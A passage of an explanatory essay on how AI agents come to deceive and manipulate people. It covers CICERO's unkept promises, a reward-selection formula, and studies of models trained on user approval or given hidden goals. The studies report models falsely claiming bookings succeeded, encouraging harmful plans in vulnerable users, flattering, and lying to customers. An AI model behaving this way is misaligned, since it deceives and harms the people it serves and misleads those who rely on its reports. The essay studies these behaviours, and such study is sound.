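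The team knew that CICERO sometimes invented details like the girlfriend. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to make up facts about its personal life, because human players often chat about theirs and CICERO had no real facts to draw on. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this, including "timezone" and "internet", but this message got through. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have increased the player's trust, which is possible, but they offer no evidence that CICERO chose it for that reason. The message was still false, and it helped to hide the fact that CICERO was not a person, which the team wanted to keep hidden. Goff said on Reddit that the team had decided against having CICERO join the chat after games because every way of doing it felt like "faking it", but this message did the same thing during a game.

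### Is a sincere promise enough?

In the narrow sense, CICERO was honest whenever its message matched its plan at that moment. But a promise usually also commits the speaker to the plan. Suppose the washing machine shop's agent tells a customer that her machine will arrive on Tuesday, as the delivery schedule shows. The shop rebuilds the schedule every few minutes and gives the slots to whoever pays most. The agent's statement was true, but the customer took a day off work because she thought the shop had committed to Tuesday. She would have had little to complain about if the agent had said that Tuesday was only the current plan and might change within the hour.

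CICERO learned the wording of its promises from people, who have reasons to keep their word. Meta's team pointed out on Reddit that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys the trust they have built. CICERO's planner did not consider that loss of trust, and it would drop a promised move for a fairly small gain.

CICERO also modelled other players as more predictable than itself. It pulled its forecasts of their moves towards what people usually do after such conversations, using six strengths of pull. Before adjustments for the position, four of the six were at least three times as strong as the pull on its own choice. Bakhtin and colleagues say they did this to give CICERO "more leeway to deviate" when the typical human move was a poor one.

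Some people find it odd to call this deception. One commenter on another blog post, *On the Diplomacy AI*, compares CICERO with the computer players in the strategy game *Civilization*, which may sign a peace treaty and then attack on the roll of a die. The comparison would be good if CICERO's opponents had known that they were playing a program and how it treated agreements. But they thought they were playing a person, and would have trusted its promises as much as anyone else's.

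A promise from CICERO could therefore be an honest report of its plan and still mislead its partner about how far to rely on it. Its developers could have reduced this problem by making CICERO send a correction when it dropped a promised move, or by making it keep its promises. Other researchers had tried a version of the second approach. For *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues built Diplomacy agents that negotiate binding contracts. Because an agent cannot break such a contract, its partner can rely on it even if the agent would not otherwise keep its word.

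### Games against people who knew

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often CICERO and human players misled and persuaded each other. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people recruited from Diplomacy forums and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. Unlike Meta's team, they told the players in advance that a machine would be in the game. Before each round of negotiation, the players entered their planned moves. During the round, they marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

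To find broken commitments, the team trained a program to extract promised moves from messages and compared these with the moves the sender made. To find persuasion, the team looked for players who made a move they had not planned after someone suggested it. People and CICERO both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
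|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are both more deceptive and more persuasive than CICERO. The conclusion about deception depends on counting broken commitments per message. CICERO sent about twice as many messages per game as a human player, and per player the difference nearly disappears, at about 1.3 broken commitments a game for CICERO and 1.4 for a person. The program that flagged broken commitments was also unreliable. In a check on about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It looked back only one message, so it may have missed more of the promises that people made over long conversations.

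These figures also don't show whether CICERO lied. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception because it leaves the other player with a false belief, while Meta argues that a change of plan is not a lie. Human players marked 318 of their own messages as lies, but CICERO could not label its messages this way. The study therefore shows that CICERO broke its word about as often as people did, or less often, but not how often it gave its word insincerely.

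Players judged 14.4% of CICERO's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at spotting lies, catching only five of the 45 that people admitted telling each other. They may also have distrusted CICERO because they had worked out which players were machines, which they got better at as each game went on. They also lied to CICERO more, in about 5% of their messages to it and 2% of their messages to each other. Their distrust may partly explain why CICERO persuaded people only half as often as other people did. It might have been more persuasive in Meta's games, where nobody knew a machine was playing.

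Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, was blunter in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), calling what CICERO says over a game "garbage" that does not reflect what it is doing. The study's own figures suggest much less dishonesty than that, although many messages in Diplomacy contain no promise to break. About half of the 8,878 passages the team annotated from human games did not refer to any move.

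CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had been no better than the human players. To see how much of its strength came from talking, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games in which CICERO played all seven powers, but only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent their normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. The largest gain, from messages about moves, was only about 0.2 supply centres, which is within the margin of error, compared with a gain of 2.8 from playing France instead of Russia.

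This is good evidence that CICERO is a strong tactician and that it gains little by talking to copies of itself. It is weaker evidence about how much CICERO gains by talking to people, since Meta's simulations had shown that the value of talking depended on who received the messages. A direct test would have a silent CICERO play against people. Meta's team said on Reddit that it had not done this because people would probably find a silent player frustrating and refuse to cooperate with it. If that is right, CICERO's messages helped it win even when they changed nobody's plans.

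## Why would pursuing a goal teach an agent to manipulate?

CICERO's language model was never rewarded for what its messages achieved. A company that trains an agent to sell would probably want to reward it for sales, and such a reward can teach the agent to manipulate people even if nobody at the company wants it to.

### How a reward selects messages

Suppose the washing machine shop's agent has only two ways to answer a customer who asks about the extended warranty. It can list what the warranty covers, and 20% of customers then buy it. Or it can falsely claim that one in five of these machines floods the kitchen, and 30% then buy it. At first the agent makes the false claim in 1% of conversations, because its training text included a few scare stories.

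The shop uses a very simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps the conversations that ended in a sale, trains the agent to imitate them, and repeats. In the first 10,000 conversations, the agent gives the list 9,900 times and makes 1,980 sales, and it tells the story 100 times and makes 30. The story therefore makes up 1.5% of the examples in the next round of training. In general, if $\pi(m)$ is the probability that the agent sends message $m$, and $q(m)$ is the share of customers who buy after hearing it, the new probability is

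$$\pi_{\text{new}}(m) = \frac{\pi(m)\,q(m)}{\sum_{m'} \pi(m')\,q(m')}$$

The denominator is the agent's average purchase rate, so any message that sells better than average becomes more common. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of the flood story by 30/20, or 1.5.

| Rounds of training | Conversations with the flood story | Sales per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20.1 |
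| 5 | 7% | 20.7 |
| 10 | 37% | 23.7 |
| 15 | 82% | 28.2 |
| 20 | 97% | 29.7 |

After five rounds the agent lies seven times as often, but sales have barely changed, so a manager who watched only sales would not notice the increase in lying. Other reinforcement learning methods update the agent by different amounts, but they also make a message more likely when its reward is above average.

In the formula, truth matters only if it changes how many people buy. If the list sold better than the flood story, the same procedure would teach the agent to use the list instead. The pressure to mislead is therefore greatest with customers who don't need the warranty, because the facts are less likely to persuade them to buy it. The procedure can reinforce only what the agent tries, so an agent that never told the flood story would never be rewarded for it.

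### Bargaining for points

The agents that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017 to divide books, hats and balls show this pressure at work. Each side's items were worth ten points in total, neither side could see the other's values, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. After a practice negotiation, the algorithm credited each word the agent had written with

$$\gamma^{T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

where $r$ is the agent's score, $\mu$ is its average score so far, $T$ is the length of the conversation and $t$ is the word's position in it. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a word ten places from the end got about 60% of the credit given to the last word. When a negotiation went better than average, everything the agent had said in it became more likely, including any pretence.

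The agents practised in 4,086 simulated conversations and regularly went back to imitating people so that their English would not drift. Some also planned ahead. Before speaking, they wrote ten candidate messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the highest expected score.

In one published negotiation, an agent of this kind valued two hats at five points each and four books and a ball at nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the person the rest. It scored the maximum of ten, and the person scored six. Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a complex skill that requires guessing what someone else believes, and that children learn relatively late. The agents may not have needed that skill, since an agent could learn to open with a large demand simply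 because doing so raises its score. The team reported "numerous cases" of feigned interest but did not say how often it happened, or whether agents that only imitated people did it less.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) made that kind of comparison in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where language models haggled over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller had a lower minimum. An agent's reward was the share of the gap between the two prices that it captured. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as a buyer or seller, and another model rated its honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness.

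Training the seller raised the average price by 0.35 or 0.47 of the gap, depending on the algorithm, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. In the more extreme case, the average price exceeded the buyer's maximum, so buyers were losing money. Training the buyer lowered prices by about 0.45 of the gap and reduced its honesty score by 0.35. When the researchers blocked messages and allowed only offers, the trained buyer lost nearly all of its price advantage, so that advantage had come mostly from what it said. The trained seller still got high prices without messages, but in one condition the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%.

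### Training on approval

Most chatbots don't negotiate prices, but companies can still reward them for how users react. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all conversations.

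Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. When users of a therapy chatbot said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, the model learned to encourage them. In a booking task, the model's attempts to book a ticket failed with an error the user could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful after this training.

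The therapy experiment also tested whether a model would treat susceptible people differently. The shop example shows why it might. Suppose 2% of customers are anxious, and the flood story doubles sales to them, from 20% to 40%, but halves sales to everyone else, from 20% to 10%. Telling everyone the story would cut sales from 20 to 10.6 per 100 conversations. Telling only the anxious customers would raise sales to 20.4. An agent that can recognise anxiety would therefore sell the most by deceiving only those customers.

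Williams and colleagues gave some simulated users a background that made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and had these users reward harmful encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still encouraged these plans when the background did not call the users gullible. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because few test questions resembled the messages that triggered this behavior.

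Attempts to stop the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. In the booking task, the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. The agent stopped claiming false bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead. The formula predicts this, because removing one successful tactic lets the next most successful one spread.

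### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This habit of telling people what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

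OpenAI had used several reward signals together, including whether answers were correct, safe and helpful. The update added one based on users' ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the episode is consistent with the reward explanation but does not prove it.

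User ratings also affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users, with good results. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user test therefore measured how much people approved of a model trained partly to win approval. The shop would make the same mistake if it used sales to check its agent's honesty.

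By Klenk's test of carelessness, a chatbot's praise is manipulative if the model gives it because praise earns good ratings, since it then doesn't depend on whether the user's idea is good. Such flattery is a milder problem than fraud, and OpenAI did not intend to sell anything with it.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used almost the same training procedure as the shop. A model wrote two pitches for a product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. They did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and told both to stay truthful. Another model then checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article.

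| Setting | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests won against the untrained model | 50.1% | 56.3% |
| Sales | Pitches that misrepresented the product | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Elections | Contests won against the untrained model | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Elections | Statements with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
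| Social media | Contests won against the untrained model | 55.4% | 52.8% |
| Social media | Posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Social media | Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons of this kind, but the evidence from sales is weak. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half, from roughly 9 pitches to 15 across 1,024 test products, and the trained model sold no better than the untrained one. Llama did sell better, with hardly any more misrepresentation. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise came from a method that also trained Llama to predict the customers' comments, and that method produced a slightly smaller gain in sales. One pitch from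 the model trained this way described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention.

The clearest result is Qwen's on social media, where false posts more than doubled as its posts became more popular, and nearly tripled, to 4.8%, with the second method. Llama's social media posts also became more popular, but disinformation in them fell. This is compatible with the formula, because competition spreads whatever the audience prefers, and Llama's audience may have preferred its accurate posts.

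El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one written before training with the second method and one after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Misrepresentation can explain little of this preference, since the checker had found it in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Most of what the model learned about selling seems to have been legitimate, or at least not false.

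### Goals given in the prompt

The goal can also come from the system prompt. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as a person choosing between two products or seeking emotional support. GPT-4o played the user in four-turn conversations, and a GPT-4o judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative tactics. Four of the five most capable models in a public ranking, all except GPT-5.4, were also the four most manipulative.

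The researchers then reran the scenarios with two of the models under different instructions. In one version, they told the assistant to pursue an outcome, such as steering the user to a particular option or making them more dependent. In the other, they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy.

With the added goal, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.70 higher for fostering dependency and 0.36 higher for emotional blackmail, and the simulated user resisted less. With the instruction to be objective, those scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Fabrication fell under both instructions, so the goal changed which tactics the model used rather than increasing all of them. GPT-5.4's effect on the user barely changed under either instruction. Yue and colleagues suggest that stronger safety training may keep a model with a goal from pressuring users effectively.

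Their scores need care because the judge may sometimes have mistaken caution for manipulation. The tactic they call strategic sandbagging was more common in conversations where the user resisted well, and DeepSeek's score for it rose when its instructions called for objectivity. The study also compared only stronger and weaker pressure, because every scenario included a private instruction stating the assistant's main objective.

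*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a test called KnownLieBench, in which a model handles customer service. In a typical case, a customer is owed a refund to their card, and the test first checks that the model knows this. The model then talks to a simulated customer, either with no conflicting goal or with a private business reason to keep the money. Nobody tells it to lie. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in about 2% of cases without the business goal and 53% with it. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied in either condition. A goal in the prompt can therefore be enough to make a model lie, but the effect depends heavily on the model.

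### When the reward changes nothing

KnownLieBench also provides the best evidence against the reward explanation. The researchers used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B to reach the outcome the company preferred. Before training, the model lied in 51% of cases where it had the business goal. Afterwards it lied in 50 to 53%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Rewarding the outcome owed to the customer was better at reducing lies, and one method cut the rate to 40%.

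The training may have been too weak to show an effect. Only 10% of the untrained model's conversations ended the way the company wanted, which left few successes to learn from, and one method ran for only 50 steps. The simulated customers also caught about two thirds of the lies. Under the formula, lying becomes more common only if it earns more reward than the alternatives, which it may not have done here. By contrast, the bargaining agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment faced partners who could not look up the other side's price.

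### How much comes from imitation?

Many models mislead people before anyone trains them to win. The five unmodified models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested scored only 1.0 to 1.3 out of 4 for honesty when they knew both sides' prices and their partner did not. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models bid for contracts against a competitor, each with a private profile of its real abilities and limits. Without permission to deceive, they made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of single-round bids.

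Models could learn to manipulate from the human writing they are trained on. A prompt that casts a model as a seller would then lead it to talk the way sellers do, even if it was never rewarded for manipulating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of the flattery in current models comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text they first learned from. Testing unmodified commercial models can't settle the question, because their developers have usually trained them on human feedback as well as text.

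Imitation explains the 2017 agents less well. Lewis and colleagues note that the people in their training data were generally honest, so a model that only imitated them would rarely write a deceptive message, even one that would score highly. Imitation also cannot explain why the same model becomes less honest after training for profit, or why Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat two groups of users differently.

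The two explanations also work together. If the shop's agent had begun by telling the flood story in 30% of conversations instead of 1%, it would have reached 76% after five rounds of training instead of 7%. It takes less reward to make manipulation routine in a model that has learned more of it from human text.

Ying and colleagues saw something like this when they let bidding agents review a session and rewrite their own strategy, without changing any weights. Deception was already the norm before the agents adapted, and adapting made it more successful. When deception was permitted, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made false claims more often.

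### Are simulated partners too easy to fool?

In nearly all of these experiments, language models stood in for the people being persuaded. A simulated customer may believe things that a real one would reject, and an agent trained on simulated customers learns to exploit their weaknesses. The 2017 experiment shows how much results against models and people can differ. Lewis and colleagues' strongest agent beat the imitation model by 8.3 points to 4.2 on average, but beat people by only 4.6 to 4.2. It negotiated stubbornly, often rewording the same demand, and people walked away even though doing so earned them nothing. They reached a deal with it only 57% of the time, compared with 77% for the imitation model.

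Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated users were unrealistic. In one task, users who followed harmful advice, such as trying smoking, had a good experience and rewarded the chatbot for it. The researchers argue that the results still matter if a small fraction of real users give feedback like this, because the model needs only a few susceptible users to learn from. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people grading their answers to factual and coding questions.

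That reply is right about the direction of the effect but not its size. Simulations can show that rewarding a model for approval pushes it towards manipulation when some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users would do so or how far real conversations would move a model. The evidence on how strongly such agents affect real people comes from different experiments.

### Does honesty pay in the end?

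A shop that lies to its customers may lose them, so a reward for profit could favour honesty when the same parties deal repeatedly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents had no reputation to protect, because they never met a partner who remembered an earlier deal with them.

Whether honesty is more profitable depends on how often customers discover the lie and how much future business the shop loses each time. The flood story brings in ten extra sales per 100 conversations. If one in ten customers who hear it later learns the truth, honesty is more profitable only if each discovery costs the shop more than one sale's worth of future business. If one in a hundred does, each discovery has to cost more than ten sales' worth. A customer whose machine never breaks down may never find out.

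The loss must also lower the agent's reward. If the shop scores each conversation at the moment of purchase, a customer who leaves a year later has no effect on training. The users in Williams and colleagues' booking task would have discovered at the airport that they had no ticket, but they had already given their thumbs-up. In KnownLieBench, customers remembered earlier cases and lost trust when they caught a lie, but nothing rewarded the models for keeping that trust. On average, models lied about as often to trusting customers as to suspicious ones. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies to suspicious customers succeeded, compared with 58% of lies to trusting ones.

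After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change should penalise lies that users eventually discover, but it could also reward an agent for making people depend on it, since a dependent user may stay satisfied for years. For this kind of reason, some researchers expect manipulation to get worse when agents plan over longer periods. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. However, the training was unstable, and they attribute the result to the limits of their method.

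## How far do such agents move people in experiments?

A March 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues comes closest to testing the kind of agent that CICERO's developers warned about, because the researchers gave a model a goal and hid it from the people the model talked to.

### A hidden goal, with and without manipulative tactics

The team ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Everyone first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read six cards that favoured one side, and the rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model always had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards the riskier of two investment funds, and in about half of the chats it was also told to use manipulative tactics. Participants then gave their opinion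 again and decided whether to act on it.

The policy questions came from national debates, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. Participants could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, which did not exist. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a fund of large companies and a fund of young technology companies, and could then stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and one less risky, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

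Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. Among people whose first choice of fund went against the hidden goal, 153 switched after reading the cards and 282 did not, giving odds of 0.54. After a chat with the model instructed to manipulate them, 327 switched and 175 did not, giving odds of 1.87. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or about 3.4. The share of people who switched less than doubled, from 35% to 65%.

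The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, followed by the odds ratio compared with the cards. People "hardened" if they started neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A dagger marks a difference from the cards that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and tactics |
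|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% (1.83)† | 49% (2.10)† |
| Policy | Hardened | 47% | 55% (1.39)† | 56% (1.46)† |
| Policy | Signed a petition | 34% | 39% (1.25)† | 40% (1.34)† |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% (3.05)† | 65% (3.44)† |
| Finance | Hardened | 17% | 42% (3.53)† | 49% (4.76)† |
| Finance | Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
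| Finance | Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38)† | 62% (1.52)† |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42)† |
| Health | Hardened | 58% | 50% (0.73)† | 59% (1.04) |
| Health | Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The chats had their largest effect in finance and a smaller one in policy. In health, the model without manipulative tactics did worse than the cards. People's opinions generally changed more than their actions. The cards were one-sided too, so the table compares the chats with biased information rather than with no information.

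Google's summary, by King, says that the AI was least effective on health. That doesn't show that people are harder to mislead about their health, because the health cards, which quoted supposed members of a focus group, were unusually persuasive and left the model less room to improve on them. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it duller to talk to.

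The team also found large differences between countries, mostly between India and the other two. However, this comparison pooled people who read a card with those who chatted. The differences may therefore reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus in general, rather than how susceptible they are to AI.

### Did the tactics do the work?

To measure how often the agent used manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy chats for eight of them, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and turning the participant against some group of people. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the prompt included instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. If these replies were spread randomly across chats, a chat with five replies would contain at least one tactic about 84% of the time with the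 instructions and 37% without them.

These extra tactics rarely changed the outcome. Only three of the 12 comparisons between the two versions of the model showed a difference larger than chance would explain. These were hardening in finance and the two opinion measures in health.

This may be partly because both versions had a hidden side to argue for. An agent can make a one-sided case by leaving out facts that weaken it, which is not one of the eight tactics. If one-sided argument accounted for most of the effect, adding appeals to fear and guilt would not have made much difference.

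Appeals to fear and guilt were among the three most common tactics, but people changed their beliefs less often in chats that contained them. They changed their beliefs more often when the model maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These links may not be causal, since a model might appeal to fear mainly with people who are already resisting. None of the tactics was significantly linked to what people did.

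Measurement error would also make any real link look weaker. The model that counted the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on hard cases. Neither experts nor lay people reliably agreed with its labels on the hard cases.

The health results are an exception. The version told to manipulate persuaded 55% of its opponents to switch, compared with 41% for the other version. The team did not count tactics in those chats. Participants rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8), so it may have persuaded more people simply because it had more to say.

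Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also found that giving a manipulative model a list of tactics made little difference. They had 233 people talk to GPT-4o about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as criticism at work. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, for example a bargain that didn't exist or a cheap product with an expensive subscription. A neutral version of the model tried to help. The prompt for a second version offered it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same prompt plus a list of established manipulation strategies.

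People who talked to the second version switched to a harmful option in 61% of financial decisions and 42% of emotional ones. The rates were about the same with the third version, at 60% and 42%. With the neutral version they were 28% and 13%, although the paper's abstract gives 36% for financial decisions. Each group had only about 40 people.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives alone are enough to influence people. But besides a hidden objective, their second version had each participant's personality scores and a prompt telling it to consider the weaknesses that went with them. The experiment therefore shows that a list of textbook strategies adds little to a model that already has instructions to exploit someone. The strategies may even have made the model's motives easier to notice, since 29% of people who discussed purchases with the third version mentioned signs of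 an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the second.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial. The team ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the transcripts. Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). The team counted movement in either direction, so this measure didn't distinguish persuading people from pushing them toward the opposite view. A small replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced belief shifts of almost exactly the same size.

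*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) reports an experiment in which people who talked to an agent with a hidden goal moved 15.3 points towards that goal on a 100-point scale. When the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the chat, people moved only 3.3 points. The tactics may have caused the shift after all. But people may also disregard any advice that appears next to a warning, manipulative or not.

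### Facts, both true and false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nineteen models tried to persuade 76,977 adults in the UK to accept a position on one of 707 political issues, and shifted their views by an average of 9.4 points out of 100. Talking to a model moved people 41 to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

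The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added only about 0.4 points, which suggests that personal data is less of a danger in political chats than many people fear. But Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Matz and colleagues that found messages tailored to a person's psychology significantly more persuasive.

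The team also built a system similar to CICERO's value filter. They trained a model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuader then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to change opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models. The effect of the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

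Choosing the reply predicted to be most persuasive also made the open models 2.2 percentage points less accurate. The drop is small, but it matters because the predictions were based on the reactions of real people, not simulated ones. Asking for facts and evidence reduced accuracy more. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

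Making more claims made the models more persuasive, but making false ones doesn't seem to have helped. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to make many claims may run out of true ones, so a sales agent pushed to do this could mislead customers without gaining anything from the falsehoods.

### Against people paid to persuade

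In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with several groups of people. One group had come through a four-round persuasion tournament, and another was made up of elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

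| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

No individual persuader outperformed the AI by a statistically significant margin. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% in the human groups.

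Most of the AI's advantage came from speed and length. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

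Participants were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the participant felt the persuader had lied. True and false claims were about equally persuasive.

The researchers also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 about what donations achieve. Others talked to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

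None of this required the AI to argue for something it knew to be false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz to test persuasion toward both true and false answers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for being right. A partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, tried to talk them into the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The quiz takers knew that the partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

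When the partner argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 89% of the time with Claude and 85% with a human. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. Some would have got those questions wrong anyway, so Claude's deception doesn't account for the full 46%. The gap between Claude and the human persuaders is a better measure of its skill at deception. Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they saw that the AI was unreliable. A customer who talks to a sales agent only once can't learn from earlier conversations that it is unreliable.

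### What carries over to ordinary life

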